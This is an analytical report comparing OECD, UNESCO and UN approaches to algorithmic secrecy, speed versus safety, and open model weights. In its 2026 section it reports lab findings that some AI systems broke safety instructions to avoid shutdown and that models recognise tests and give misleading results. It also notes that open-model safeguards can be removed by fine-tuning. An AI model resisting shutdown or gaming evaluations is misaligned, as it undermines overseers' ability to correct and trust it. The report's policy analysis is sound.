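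To meet the **necessity** condition, the agency must show that it needs the secrecy to achieve a legitimate aim. The aim is rarely in doubt. In the SyRI case, the Dutch government put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the court agreed that there was a pressing need to act. The court did not require the government to prove beforehand that SyRI worked, so its test was more lenient than the medical-ethics condition, which requires a realistic chance of success.

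Whether secrecy is necessary depends on the information. One warning sign in the Dutch case was a bank account that the tax authority knew about but the benefits office didn't. Publishing this warning sign would do little harm, since the easiest way for most people to avoid suspicion is to declare the account. Publishing the scoring could do more harm. SyRI gave points for each warning sign and produced a potential hit only above a threshold, so a fraudster who knew the points could try to stay just below it. An agency could probably justify withholding the points and the threshold, but not the whole list of warning signs.

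A recent French case suggests that agencies can overstate the need for secrecy. Cnaf, the national family benefits agency, published the source code of its current model on its website on 15 January 2026, after earlier refusing to disclose it, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). La Quadrature du Net is a digital-rights group that is challenging Cnaf's scoring in court. Cnaf says the model helps it target checks so that it can correct errors and find people it has underpaid as well as overpaid. It has also published the model's criteria. Yet in a brief dated 20 January, Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of the code, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court. Having published the code itself, Cnaf can hardly argue that secrecy is necessary. The release doesn't prove that publication is harmless, though, because fraudsters may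 take time to use the code.

Proportionality then requires the agency to weigh what secrecy achieves against the harm it does. Suppose the agency screens 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and the model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,600 fraudsters and 4,900 honest people, so about three-quarters of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. If publishing the main factors cut the detection rate from 80% to 70%, another 200 fraudsters would escape.

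The agency has to weigh those 200 against 4,900 honest people who would otherwise have little idea why they were under suspicion. Some secrecy may be proportionate if suspicion leads only to a phone call, but almost certainly not if it stops someone's rent money.

SyRI failed at this stage because the court held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, largely because nobody outside the government could check the risk model. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report, which officials could keep for two years without telling them. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, such as bias about a person's immigration background, and officials had used it only in so-called problem districts. The judges could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk, because they couldn't see how the model worked either. The court therefore needed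 some transparency to do the weighing at all.

Even an agency that passes all three steps could not keep everything secret under UNESCO's text. Paragraph 38 would still give claimants access to the reasons for a decision affecting their rights, and to a staff member who can correct it. Paragraph 39 says transparency may also require sharing code or datasets where there are serious threats to human rights. Paragraph 57 tells public authorities to prohibit the use of a model that violates rights, even if it has been published. La Quadrature du Net makes a similar point about Cnaf's algorithm, saying that a 2025 internal study recognised its discriminatory effects.

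### What the OECD text leaves open

The same agency would have a much easier time under the OECD's principles.

| Step | UNESCO | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Required for any limit on human rights (11) | General respect for the rule of law (1.2); no separate legal basis for secrecy |
| Necessity | Required (11, 25) | Left open |
| Proportionality | Required (11, 26) | Left open |
| Minimum for the claimant | Reasons, and a member of staff who can correct the decision (38) | Information that enables a challenge, "appropriate to the context" (1.3) |
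| Who decides | Left open, apart from consultation and oversight | Left open |

The OECD's commentary says that disclosure to people that they are dealing with AI should be in proportion to the importance of the interaction. This would favour telling claimants more when their income is at stake, but it doesn't require the agency to show that its secrecy is proportionate. The commentary also says that transparency does not generally extend to source code, so Cnaf went further than the OECD asks.

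The claimant should still get enough information to challenge the output, because the words "where feasible and useful" do not apply to that part of principle 1.3. An agency that told the claimant nothing would be hard to defend, but one that said only "your declared income did not match our records" might well comply.

A UN agency that used a similar model to check aid payments would be somewhere in between. Proportionality is one of the UN system's own principles, so the agency would have to ask whether its secrecy went too far. Proportionality has a clearer role in UNESCO's text, where it is both a principle and the method for settling conflicts among the other principles.

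### Is a fixed ranking better?

Critics object that principles without a ranking can justify almost any decision. Under the OECD's text, one agency could publish its entire model, citing transparency, while another published almost nothing, citing security, and both could honestly say they had considered the principles as a whole. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that high-level principles can look like the outcome of a debate when they are "simply postponing it". *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports the same complaint from other critics, including the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) describes how this leaves software engineers unable to tell which principle takes precedence.

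People can also be tempted to pick whichever principle is convenient. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes one approach in which software agents settle a conflict between norms by choosing the norm that best serves their own goals. A fraud unit that used this approach would always choose secrecy.

But a fixed ranking that suits one context can fail in another. Whittlestone and colleagues discuss a British parliamentary committee's view that no AI system should have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. This rule puts explanation above all other principles, which suits a benefits agency quite well. In a hospital, it could rule out a system that diagnoses disease more accurately than doctors but can't fully explain how, even if every patient wanted to use it. Putting privacy first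 would protect patients' records but might stop the benefits agency from checking anyone's income. Societies also differ in how much weight they give to privacy, so they would find it hard to agree on an international ranking.

This is a good argument against ranking, but it does little to defend the OECD's text, because ranking isn't the only alternative. UNESCO's limits rule out the worst decisions in both the hospital and the benefits office without ranking everything else. But they don't settle conflicts between rights. Giving human rights "precedence" doesn't help if one claimant's right to challenge a decision depends on seeing data that another has a right to keep private.

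Another reply is to make the principles more specific. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that the usual complaint that principles are too abstract is a reason to narrow them until they set definite requirements for a particular setting. For benefit fraud, the requirement might be to publish all the factors, withhold the threshold, and give reasons before stopping any payment. This is more useful than "be transparent", though someone still has to decide what the rule should be. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) defends the older idea that principles are a starting point people can share "even when disagreeing about specific applications". That is reasonable for a discussion among experts, but it offers less reassurance to someone whose benefits have stopped.

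The main weakness of UNESCO's method is that the result depends on who applies it. The Dutch government thought SyRI was proportionate, citing limits on who could use the data, how long they could keep it and who could see the reports, but the court found the same safeguards insufficient. Sanderson and colleagues similarly point out that different developers could follow the medical-ethics conditions and still reach different decisions. They recommend that organisations record and justify each trade-off, and *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) proposes training staff to look for alternatives first and then explain their priorities.

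Written reasons help only if someone independent can review them. Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, argues that AI principles need a lasting institutional process to clarify them and give them legitimacy. The Dutch campaigners could go to court and rely on a binding treaty. A claimant relying on UNESCO's recommendation alone would have a better argument than one relying on the OECD's, but no forum in which to bring a claim.

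## How do governance bodies weigh speed against safety?

None of the main intergovernmental texts lists speed as a principle, but governments include it indirectly, mostly through clauses saying that safety measures should not hold back innovation. The OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly want AI to arrive both quickly and safely, but they don't say which should take priority when developers can't do both. All three support testing AI systems and withdrawing harmful ones, but none says when anyone should slow or stop AI development.

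### The clauses on pace

The OECD favours speed most openly. Its recommendation had 49 Adherents by April 2026, according to the law firm White & Case. In the preamble, the OECD calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate". In Recommendation 2.3, it asks governments for "agile" policies that help trustworthy systems get from research into operation. It says governments should consider letting developers try out systems in a controlled environment, often called a regulatory sandbox, and then scale them up. It also says governments should set outcomes and leave companies some choice over how to reach them.

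The OECD sees little conflict between speed and safety because it treats trust as a commercial advantage. In its preamble, it describes trust as a key factor in whether people adopt AI and looks forward to trustworthiness becoming "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". A developer that takes the time to test will win business if customers prefer safe systems, but that assumption about customers could be wrong.

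UNESCO's Recommendation expresses more concern about the pace of AI development. Its preamble acknowledges that rapid development makes ethical governance harder and that some people would prefer not to take part in every new technology. But it also says that addressing risks "should not hamper innovation and development". Paragraph 56 applies this to AI certification schemes, which should not hinder innovation or burden small companies with excessive paperwork.

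UNESCO's main response to fast-moving technology is to speed up lawmaking. In paragraph 69, it encourages governments to use sandboxes and "policy prototypes" to try out regulations before adopting them. The OECD would use sandboxes to test AI systems, while UNESCO would also use them to test laws.

UNESCO also has the most cautious clause in the three texts. Under paragraph 25, wherever harm might occur, there should be a risk assessment and measures "to preclude the occurrence of such harm". A strict reading would delay a release until those measures were ready.

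In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly says that safety standards should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation". It also encourages testing before deployment, but in the same clause it asks for measures "that promote innovation". A government that disliked a six-month test could cite those words against it, and another could reply that finding a fault early saves a product from failing later. The Assembly is mainly concerned about developing countries, which it says face "unique challenges in keeping pace".

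These clauses explicitly protect innovation from safety measures. The protection of safety from innovation depends largely on adjectives. The OECD promotes innovation in "trustworthy" AI, and the Assembly promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. These words do little to restrain a developer who is sure that its product is trustworthy.

### Does any text say when to stop?

The clauses on withdrawing harmful systems mostly apply once a system is in use. The OECD places the decision to retire a system in the life cycle's "operation and monitoring phase", which comes after release. UNESCO also asks authorities to consider whether using AI is appropriate in the first place.

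These provisions all concern a particular system and what someone does with it. They contain no instruction that a laboratory should wait before training a much more capable model.

Companies have made the clearest commitment about when to stop. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), developers promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they will stay below them. In the extreme case where they cannot, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

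The word "develop" makes this stronger than anything in the intergovernmental texts. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has reached it, taking advice from governments "as appropriate". The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It adds that most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to make some of these practices law.

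### Why two careful developers might both rush

A company that holds back alone may lose to a rival that doesn't. Game theorists usually model this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. The small example below uses invented numbers.

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model and can either test it for six months or ship it now. The market is worth 12. If they release at the same time, they get 6 each, but if one ships first, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Testing costs 1. Every untested model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs each developer 20, because customers would leave both, so each untested model costs each developer 2 on average.

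The table gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B tests | B ships now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | −1, 8 |
| **A ships now** | 8, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 8 by shipping and only 5 by testing. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and loses 1 by testing. Whatever B does, A does better by shipping, and the same is true of B. So both ship and get 2 each, although each would get 5 if both tested.

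Most of the duties in the principle sets apply to each actor separately. The OECD asks each AI actor to manage the risks of its own systems, and UNESCO asks AI actors to test before release. If one developer complies and a competitor doesn't, the first ends up worse off and the competitor's untested model still reaches the public. The Asilomar clause against cutting corners on safety addresses this problem more directly because it calls for competing teams to cooperate, but it gives them no way to check on one another. White & Case notes that an OECD expert group has since urged governments to cooperate on "competitive race dynamics", although the OECD recommendation itself has no clause on this.

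Several things could change the numbers:

- **A penalty.** Shipping untested gains a developer 3, whatever the other does, so an expected penalty above 3 makes testing the better choice. If regulators catch only half of offenders, the fine has to exceed 6.
- **Choosier customers.** If shipping first captured less than 7 of the 12, both developers would test without any penalty. The OECD's hope that trustworthiness will become a selling point amounts to this.
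- **Better evidence of danger.** If the developers learned that the chance of an accident was above 25%, the expected loss from each untested model would exceed 5, and shipping early would no longer pay.
- **Repeated releases.** If A and B expect to compete over many models, and can see whether the other tested, each can threaten to stop testing if the other cheats. Cheating then gains 3 once and costs 3 in every later round. This fails if the first winner gets a permanent lead.

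The penalty has to apply to both companies. Suppose only A's government imposes a fine of 4. A tests its model, B ships without testing, and A ends up with −1. The public is somewhat safer, with one untested model on the market instead of two, but A has lost to a foreign competitor. Governments' fear of this outcome probably explains much of the wording about not hindering innovation.

The example is too pessimistic about testing, because real developers do test their models. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, but they still released the models. The example also counts only the developers' own losses. If an accident also hurt people who never bought the product, rushing would harm society more than the table shows.

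### What the summits agreed

Since 2023, governments have met at a series of AI summits, each with its own declaration. The official names roughly reflect a shift in emphasis, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park in England to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and then the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi.

| Meeting | Who endorsed the text | How it treats risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Main subject |
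| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | One of three linked goals |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Plan to define "severe" risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Part of one priority out of six |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91 | One pillar out of seven |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Both the United States and China endorsed it. It also asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. It describes understanding the risks and how to address them as especially urgent. It gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including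 through testing, but does not suggest that they should build those systems more slowly.

In Seoul, leaders declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be "interrelated goals", according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Related goals can still compete for time. The ministers who met the next day had a more specific plan, which was to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples were models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

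This agreement was the closest governments came to a shared stop condition, though the ministers did not say what should happen when a model crossed a threshold. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the session but did not join the agreement.

The Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) among others, contains no thresholds. It praises the earlier summits for their work on safety and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. Its first priority is reducing digital divides. The second mentions safety as one of seven adjectives, and the third is making innovation thrive. China and India signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not (Business Standard, 2025), although the UK had hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second. Their decision not to sign doesn't by itself show whether they found the statement too weak on safety or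 too restrictive.

Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the United States, China, the EU and the UK among those endorsing the New Delhi declaration. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the original count of 88 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count. The preamble, as reported in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), states that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. "Secure and trusted AI" is one pillar of the declaration, alongside others on economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI resources. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary.

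Between Seoul and New Delhi, the number of endorsements rose as the emphasis on danger fell. This is probably both because governments found it easier to agree on benefits and because newer participants changed the agenda. New Delhi was the first of these summits in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and many of the newer participants have more trouble getting access to AI than controlling it. Governments now have a very widely endorsed declaration, but the Paris statement that was meant to follow the 2024 ministerial meeting does not include the severe-risk thresholds ministers planned there.

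### The warning and the timetable in 2026

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) concludes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel expects that, at that rate, agents will "soon" do work that takes programmers days or weeks.

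The panel also found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. Bengio and colleagues had reported the same testing problem in February.

This weakens the safety clauses in all the principle sets, since most of those clauses rely on testing. Governments could persuade every developer to test for six months and still learn too little if a model behaved well only during the tests. In the example above, A and B would both pay for their tests but still face some of the risk of an accident.

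The panel's members come from 37 countries and wrote the report in about a month and a half, using evidence up to May. In the United Nations transcript of the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa says that because so many scientists had to negotiate towards the centre, the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is plausible, and it makes the panel's warning harder to dismiss as alarmist. But the report is not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report, because Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the panel. Agreement between the two therefore counts as rather less than two separate findings.

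The panel does not recommend policy. At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why it had not called for an international body to review models before release. The reporter said the US government had taken away two models, Mythos and Fable 5, and restored them only the night before. The co-chairs replied that recommendations would politicise their work. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the decision with the governments whose companies are racing.

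Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The UN panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting, because by the time good evidence exists it may be too late to use it. In the two-developer example, the developers would stop racing if they learned that the chance of an accident was above 25%, but the most convincing evidence of this would be the accidents themselves.

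UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch, "do not wait". He was asking them to agree on shared rules quickly, and did not ask developers to stop.

The EU, which does have binding rules, gave companies more time to comply. White & Case reports that the EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

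The Commission's main reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. Companies would struggle to prove that they meet an unfinished standard, and a rushed one might be among the ineffective rules that Bengio and colleagues warn about. But delaying the penalties also delays their deterrent effect, and companies that prepared on time have spent money that their rivals could put off spending. The postponement matters less for the race to build the most capable models, because the act covers general-purpose models under separate duties.

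### Adoption, delay, a pause or resilience

People who accept the panel's findings still disagree about what to do. The most comfortable position is that safety makes AI spread faster, because governments would then hardly have to choose between speed and safety. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption", and the leaders at the Seoul summit called safety "a key element" of responsible innovation.

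The recent record doesn't support the argument that safety encourages adoption very well. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and in July the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. Both also found serious gaps in safety, so evidently a great many people will use a system without waiting for proof that it is safe. The argument is stronger for hospitals and banks, which have to answer for mistakes. It is weakest for rare catastrophes, because customers can't tell which products are less likely to cause them.

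A second position is that delay hurts people too, especially in poorer countries. The UN panel describes health workers in low-resource areas who give better care with AI tools adapted to local languages. If a rule delays such a tool for a year, some patients miss out on that better care. Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, wrote in a foreword to their report that governments must close the gaps in risk management "alongside innovation".

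This is a strong argument against burdening every ordinary use of AI with heavy rules, but a weaker one against restraint in developing the most advanced models. A rural clinic needs electricity, trained staff and a cheap tool that works in its patients' language, and it could wait for the next advanced model. The UN panel says that access alone does not bring equal benefits. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in a press release that "AI will not close divides by itself" (United Nations, 2026). Slowing development would still do the clinic some harm, because today's most advanced model tends to become a cheap one later. But poorer countries also have more to fear from a careless release, since most cannot test the models they import.

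Supporters of a pause or ban, such as the signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement, think nobody should build the most capable systems until scientists know how to control them. The panel's findings support their case, because if losing control of an AI system might be permanent, there would be no chance to correct the mistake. A pause that applied to everyone would also address the race directly, since neither developer could gain by going first.

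The difficulty is getting everyone to comply. In the example, a developer that breaks a joint promise to test gets 8 while the honest one loses 1, so a pause without inspections would reward cheating. A long pause would also forgo medical and scientific benefits. And if companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, capabilities might jump when it ended. Governments could answer some of these objections by agreeing to stop development only when a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to copy itself without permission, so that little would be lost until then. The Seoul ministers had begun to work on thresholds of roughly this kind, which makes it more regrettable that the Paris statement omitted them.

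In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put resilience first, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for instance by repairing vulnerable software quickly or keeping a hospital running when its computers fail. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. That would leave time to prepare, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence. All three also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which has a section on resilience.

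The main advantage of resilience is that a country can build it without its rivals' cooperation. It also makes a race less harmful. If better defences halved the harm from an accident, two developers who both rushed would get 4 each instead of 2, close to the 5 each would get if both tested. But the reward for shipping first would rise from 8 to 9, and the penalty needed to make both test would rise from 3 to 4. A government that invested in resilience and relaxed its safety rules could therefore end up with more but milder accidents.

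That trade-off makes sense for accidents people can recover from, such as most fraud and many cyberattacks, but not if a single accident could be irreversible. Supporters of resilience and supporters of a pause disagree mainly about how likely an irreversible accident is and how quickly the worst harms would arrive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. If they are right, institutions may have years to adapt. But if AI starts to improve itself much faster than they expect, a hospital that needs three years to replace its computers won't have enough time.

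## How do they weigh open release against controlled sharing?

A developer releasing a model has to decide how much of it to share. It can publish the weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Under controlled sharing, it instead keeps the weights and gives chosen recipients access on agreed conditions.

The OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly all want countries to share AI more widely, but none says when a developer should publish or withhold a model's weights. A company could satisfy most of their clauses on sharing without letting anyone download a model.

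### What "open" and "sharing" can mean

Both words cover several arrangements, which differ in what the recipient can do and in whether the developer can change its mind later.

| What the developer shares | What others can do | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Learn the method and try to repeat it | No |
| Open-source code | Run, inspect and change the program | No |
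| Open weights | Run, copy and retrain the model | No |
| Paid access | Use the model on the developer's computers | Yes |
| Access for chosen partners | Whatever the agreement allows | Partly, since a partner may leak |
| Economic benefits | Receive money, training or cheaper services | Only future benefits |

People often call any downloadable model "open source". According to the OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, that term is a misleading legacy from software. A traditional program is mostly source code, but an AI model also has weights, training data and documentation, and a developer can publish some of these without the others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. Apertus, a Swiss language model, is an exception.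 Switzerland, in its comments on a UN draft, recommended citing it as an example of an open-source model with open data.

Being able to download a model is also different from being able to run it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Maier notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, so storing them in memory requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A rural clinic can't afford that, but it may still benefit because several companies can host the same open model and compete on price.

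### What the clauses support

| Form of sharing | OECD recommendation | UNESCO recommendation | Resolution 78/265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Consider investing in open science (2.1a) | Promote equitable access to AI knowledge (8e) | Spread knowledge "on mutually agreed terms" (3) |
| Open-source code | Consider investing in open-source tools (2.1b) | Consider open repositories for publicly funded or publicly held code (75) | Study the benefits and risks of open-source AI (6o) |
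| Open weights | Not named, but models count as "AI knowledge" (2.2, 2.5b) | Not named | Not named separately |
| Paid access | Foster access to AI technologies (2.2) | Make the benefits of AI accessible to all (28) | Promote access to safe systems (4g) |
| Chosen partners | Consider data trusts (2.2) | Consider data trusts (75); create secure data spaces (77) | Transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms" (4a, 4f) |
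| Economic benefits | Share benefits broadly and fairly (2.4c) | "Responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced countries (28) | Help developing countries gain equitable access to benefits (4) |

The OECD asks governments to foster mechanisms for sharing AI knowledge "as appropriate". Its definition of AI knowledge includes code and models, so the clause could support publishing weights. But the definition also includes know-how, training programmes and best practices, so a government that only ran workshops for foreign officials could fairly say it had shared AI knowledge.

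UNESCO is more specific about public money. Under paragraph 75, governments should consider open repositories for data and source code that they hold or have paid for. This probably covers some models too, because the OECD's primer groups a model's weights with its data. On that reading, a language model that a state university trained with public funds would be a natural candidate for release. Paragraph 77 only encourages private companies to share the data they collect, "as appropriate". If a company is asked for its code or datasets under paragraph 39 because of a serious threat to human rights, it could show them to a court or an auditor instead of publishing them.

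The UN General Assembly resolution leaves the most control with the technology's owner. The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" qualifies at least four of its clauses on spreading knowledge, technology and information, so a company can ask for payment, impose conditions or refuse. The resolution mentions open-source AI once, as a subject to study, in a clause encouraging research and cooperation to "understand, balance and address" the benefits and risks of AI in development.

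The Global Digital Compact is more favorable to open release. It counts open-source software and open AI models among "digital public goods" and commits governments to developing and spreading safe and secure versions of them. But a digital public good must also "do no harm", and almost any capable model can do some harm if misused. The Compact therefore endorses open models in general without settling which ones qualify.

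A company can share a good deal without releasing its model openly. It might keep its best model on its own servers, sell access cheaply to clinics in poor countries, and pay for local staff to learn to adapt it. Another company might publish weights that only large firms can afford to run and offer no help, which would share rather little. The General Assembly's clauses fit the first company's approach better. So do UNESCO's up to a point, although paragraph 28 says that the least advanced countries should also participate in the life cycle of AI systems, which involves more than buying access.

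### Arguments about open weights

Supporters of open weights argue first that they widen access. According to the OECD's summary of its primer, start-ups, researchers and smaller governments can adapt an open model without paying to train their own. A hospital can also run one on its own computers, so patient records never have to leave the building. The OECD found that open models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models in 2025.

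Another argument for open release is that outside experts can check the weights for bias and security flaws without asking the developer's permission. A developer could also give researchers access under an agreement, but it would then choose who examines its model. Even with the weights, an expert who lacks the training data may not discover why a model behaves as it does, or may miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

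Open weights also spread power. A company that sells access to a closed model can raise its price, change it or withdraw it, and its government can order it to do so, but a downloaded copy of an open model keeps working. This matters most to countries without leading developers of their own. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), these countries face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. But publishing weights doesn't spread the ability to train the next model, which stays with the few companies that have enough chips.

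Downloaded copies of a model are dependable because they are permanent. That permanence is also the main argument against open release, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is out. Waiting can therefore be better even when releasing now has a positive expected value. As an invented example, suppose publishing a model now would bring benefits worth 12, with a 10% chance that the model proves dangerous and does harm worth 100. The expected value is 12 − 10 = 2. Suppose also that six months of hosted access would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but would reduce the benefits by 3. The developer could then publish only if the model was safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. With these benefits and harms, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 3.3%.

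This example assumes that no one else will publish a similar model in the meantime. If a rival is certain to publish one next week, the harm will happen anyway and waiting achieves little. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over how likely such a release is.

The other main objection is that people can get around an open model's safeguards with certain prompts, or remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can do little to enforce it. For example, Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

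Closed models have weak safeguards too, and users regularly get around them. But a company hosting a model can monitor its users, close an account and fix the weakness for everyone, while the old version of an open model stays in circulation even after a fix.

### Measuring the added risk

The OECD's primer suggests looking at marginal risk, the extra danger from publishing a model's weights compared with keeping the model closed or with tools people already have. Publishing adds little risk if a criminal could get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model, but it adds a lot if the model can do something new and has few safeguards.

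Assessing marginal risk is a better approach than arguing over whether openness is good, but the result depends on which models are used as the baseline. The OECD warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk add up. If developers allowed each new open model to be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, the eighth release could be more than twice as dangerous as the original model, even though every release had passed the test. The OECD therefore says marginal assessments should be part of a wider risk-management strategy.

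The OECD's more recent work concentrates on the benefits of openness. *Digital Watch's OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* describes an OECD paper on how open models can help countries keep control of sensitive data and depend less on foreign suppliers. The paper leaves the risks to future research, so a government would need other sources to weigh them against these benefits.

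Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system, in which a developer earns the right to release a model more openly by showing that it is safe. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published their report, wants national AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and test models against specific threats. Developers could present a "safety case", a structured argument made up of precise claims about a model and the evidence for each. A developer might begin with paid access, then give the weights to vetted universities, and publish them only after both stages had gone well.

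The proposal's weakness is enforcement. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In their 2025 example, Anthropic flagged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so the scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, and no common standard required anyone to check whether it was.

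### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot came close to a graded release in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it first offered the model on its own services and promised the weights by 4 November. It had earlier noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued. Maier writes that Moonshot traced this to security material in two stages of training and removed the material from both, but kept general coding tasks.

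Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. Each was given the source code, a short hint and three attempts to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also reports scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Released K3.1 Pro (81.0%) by comparison |
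|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

The filtering helped only a little. It doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails on one flaw can try another. Filtering does leave less hidden skill for someone to unlock than training a model to refuse. But an attacker with the weights could probably restore much of the missing skill by fine-tuning the model on hacking material.

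K3.1 Pro's marginal risk depends on which model it is compared with. It adds a great deal of hacking ability over Moonshot's own previous model, but none that the public didn't already have from DeepSeek's model.

Moonshot's stated principle is that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Few developers have committed to a real limit like this one, but it rises whenever closed models improve, so it delays the open release of dangerous abilities without ruling it out. It also assumes that criminals already have full use of any ability that a company sells under supervision.

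Independent tests roughly support the claimed delay. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reports that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. In July the institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held.

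That gap gives defenders time. If a closed model can find a flaw in January, a bank has perhaps until the summer to repair it before anyone can find it with a free, downloadable model. Moonshot also argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. Both points are fair, but they depend on defenders using the time and the tools, and many small organisations will use neither.

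### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of open-weight Chinese models. The committees had spent seven months on it, and the Select Committee announced it under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

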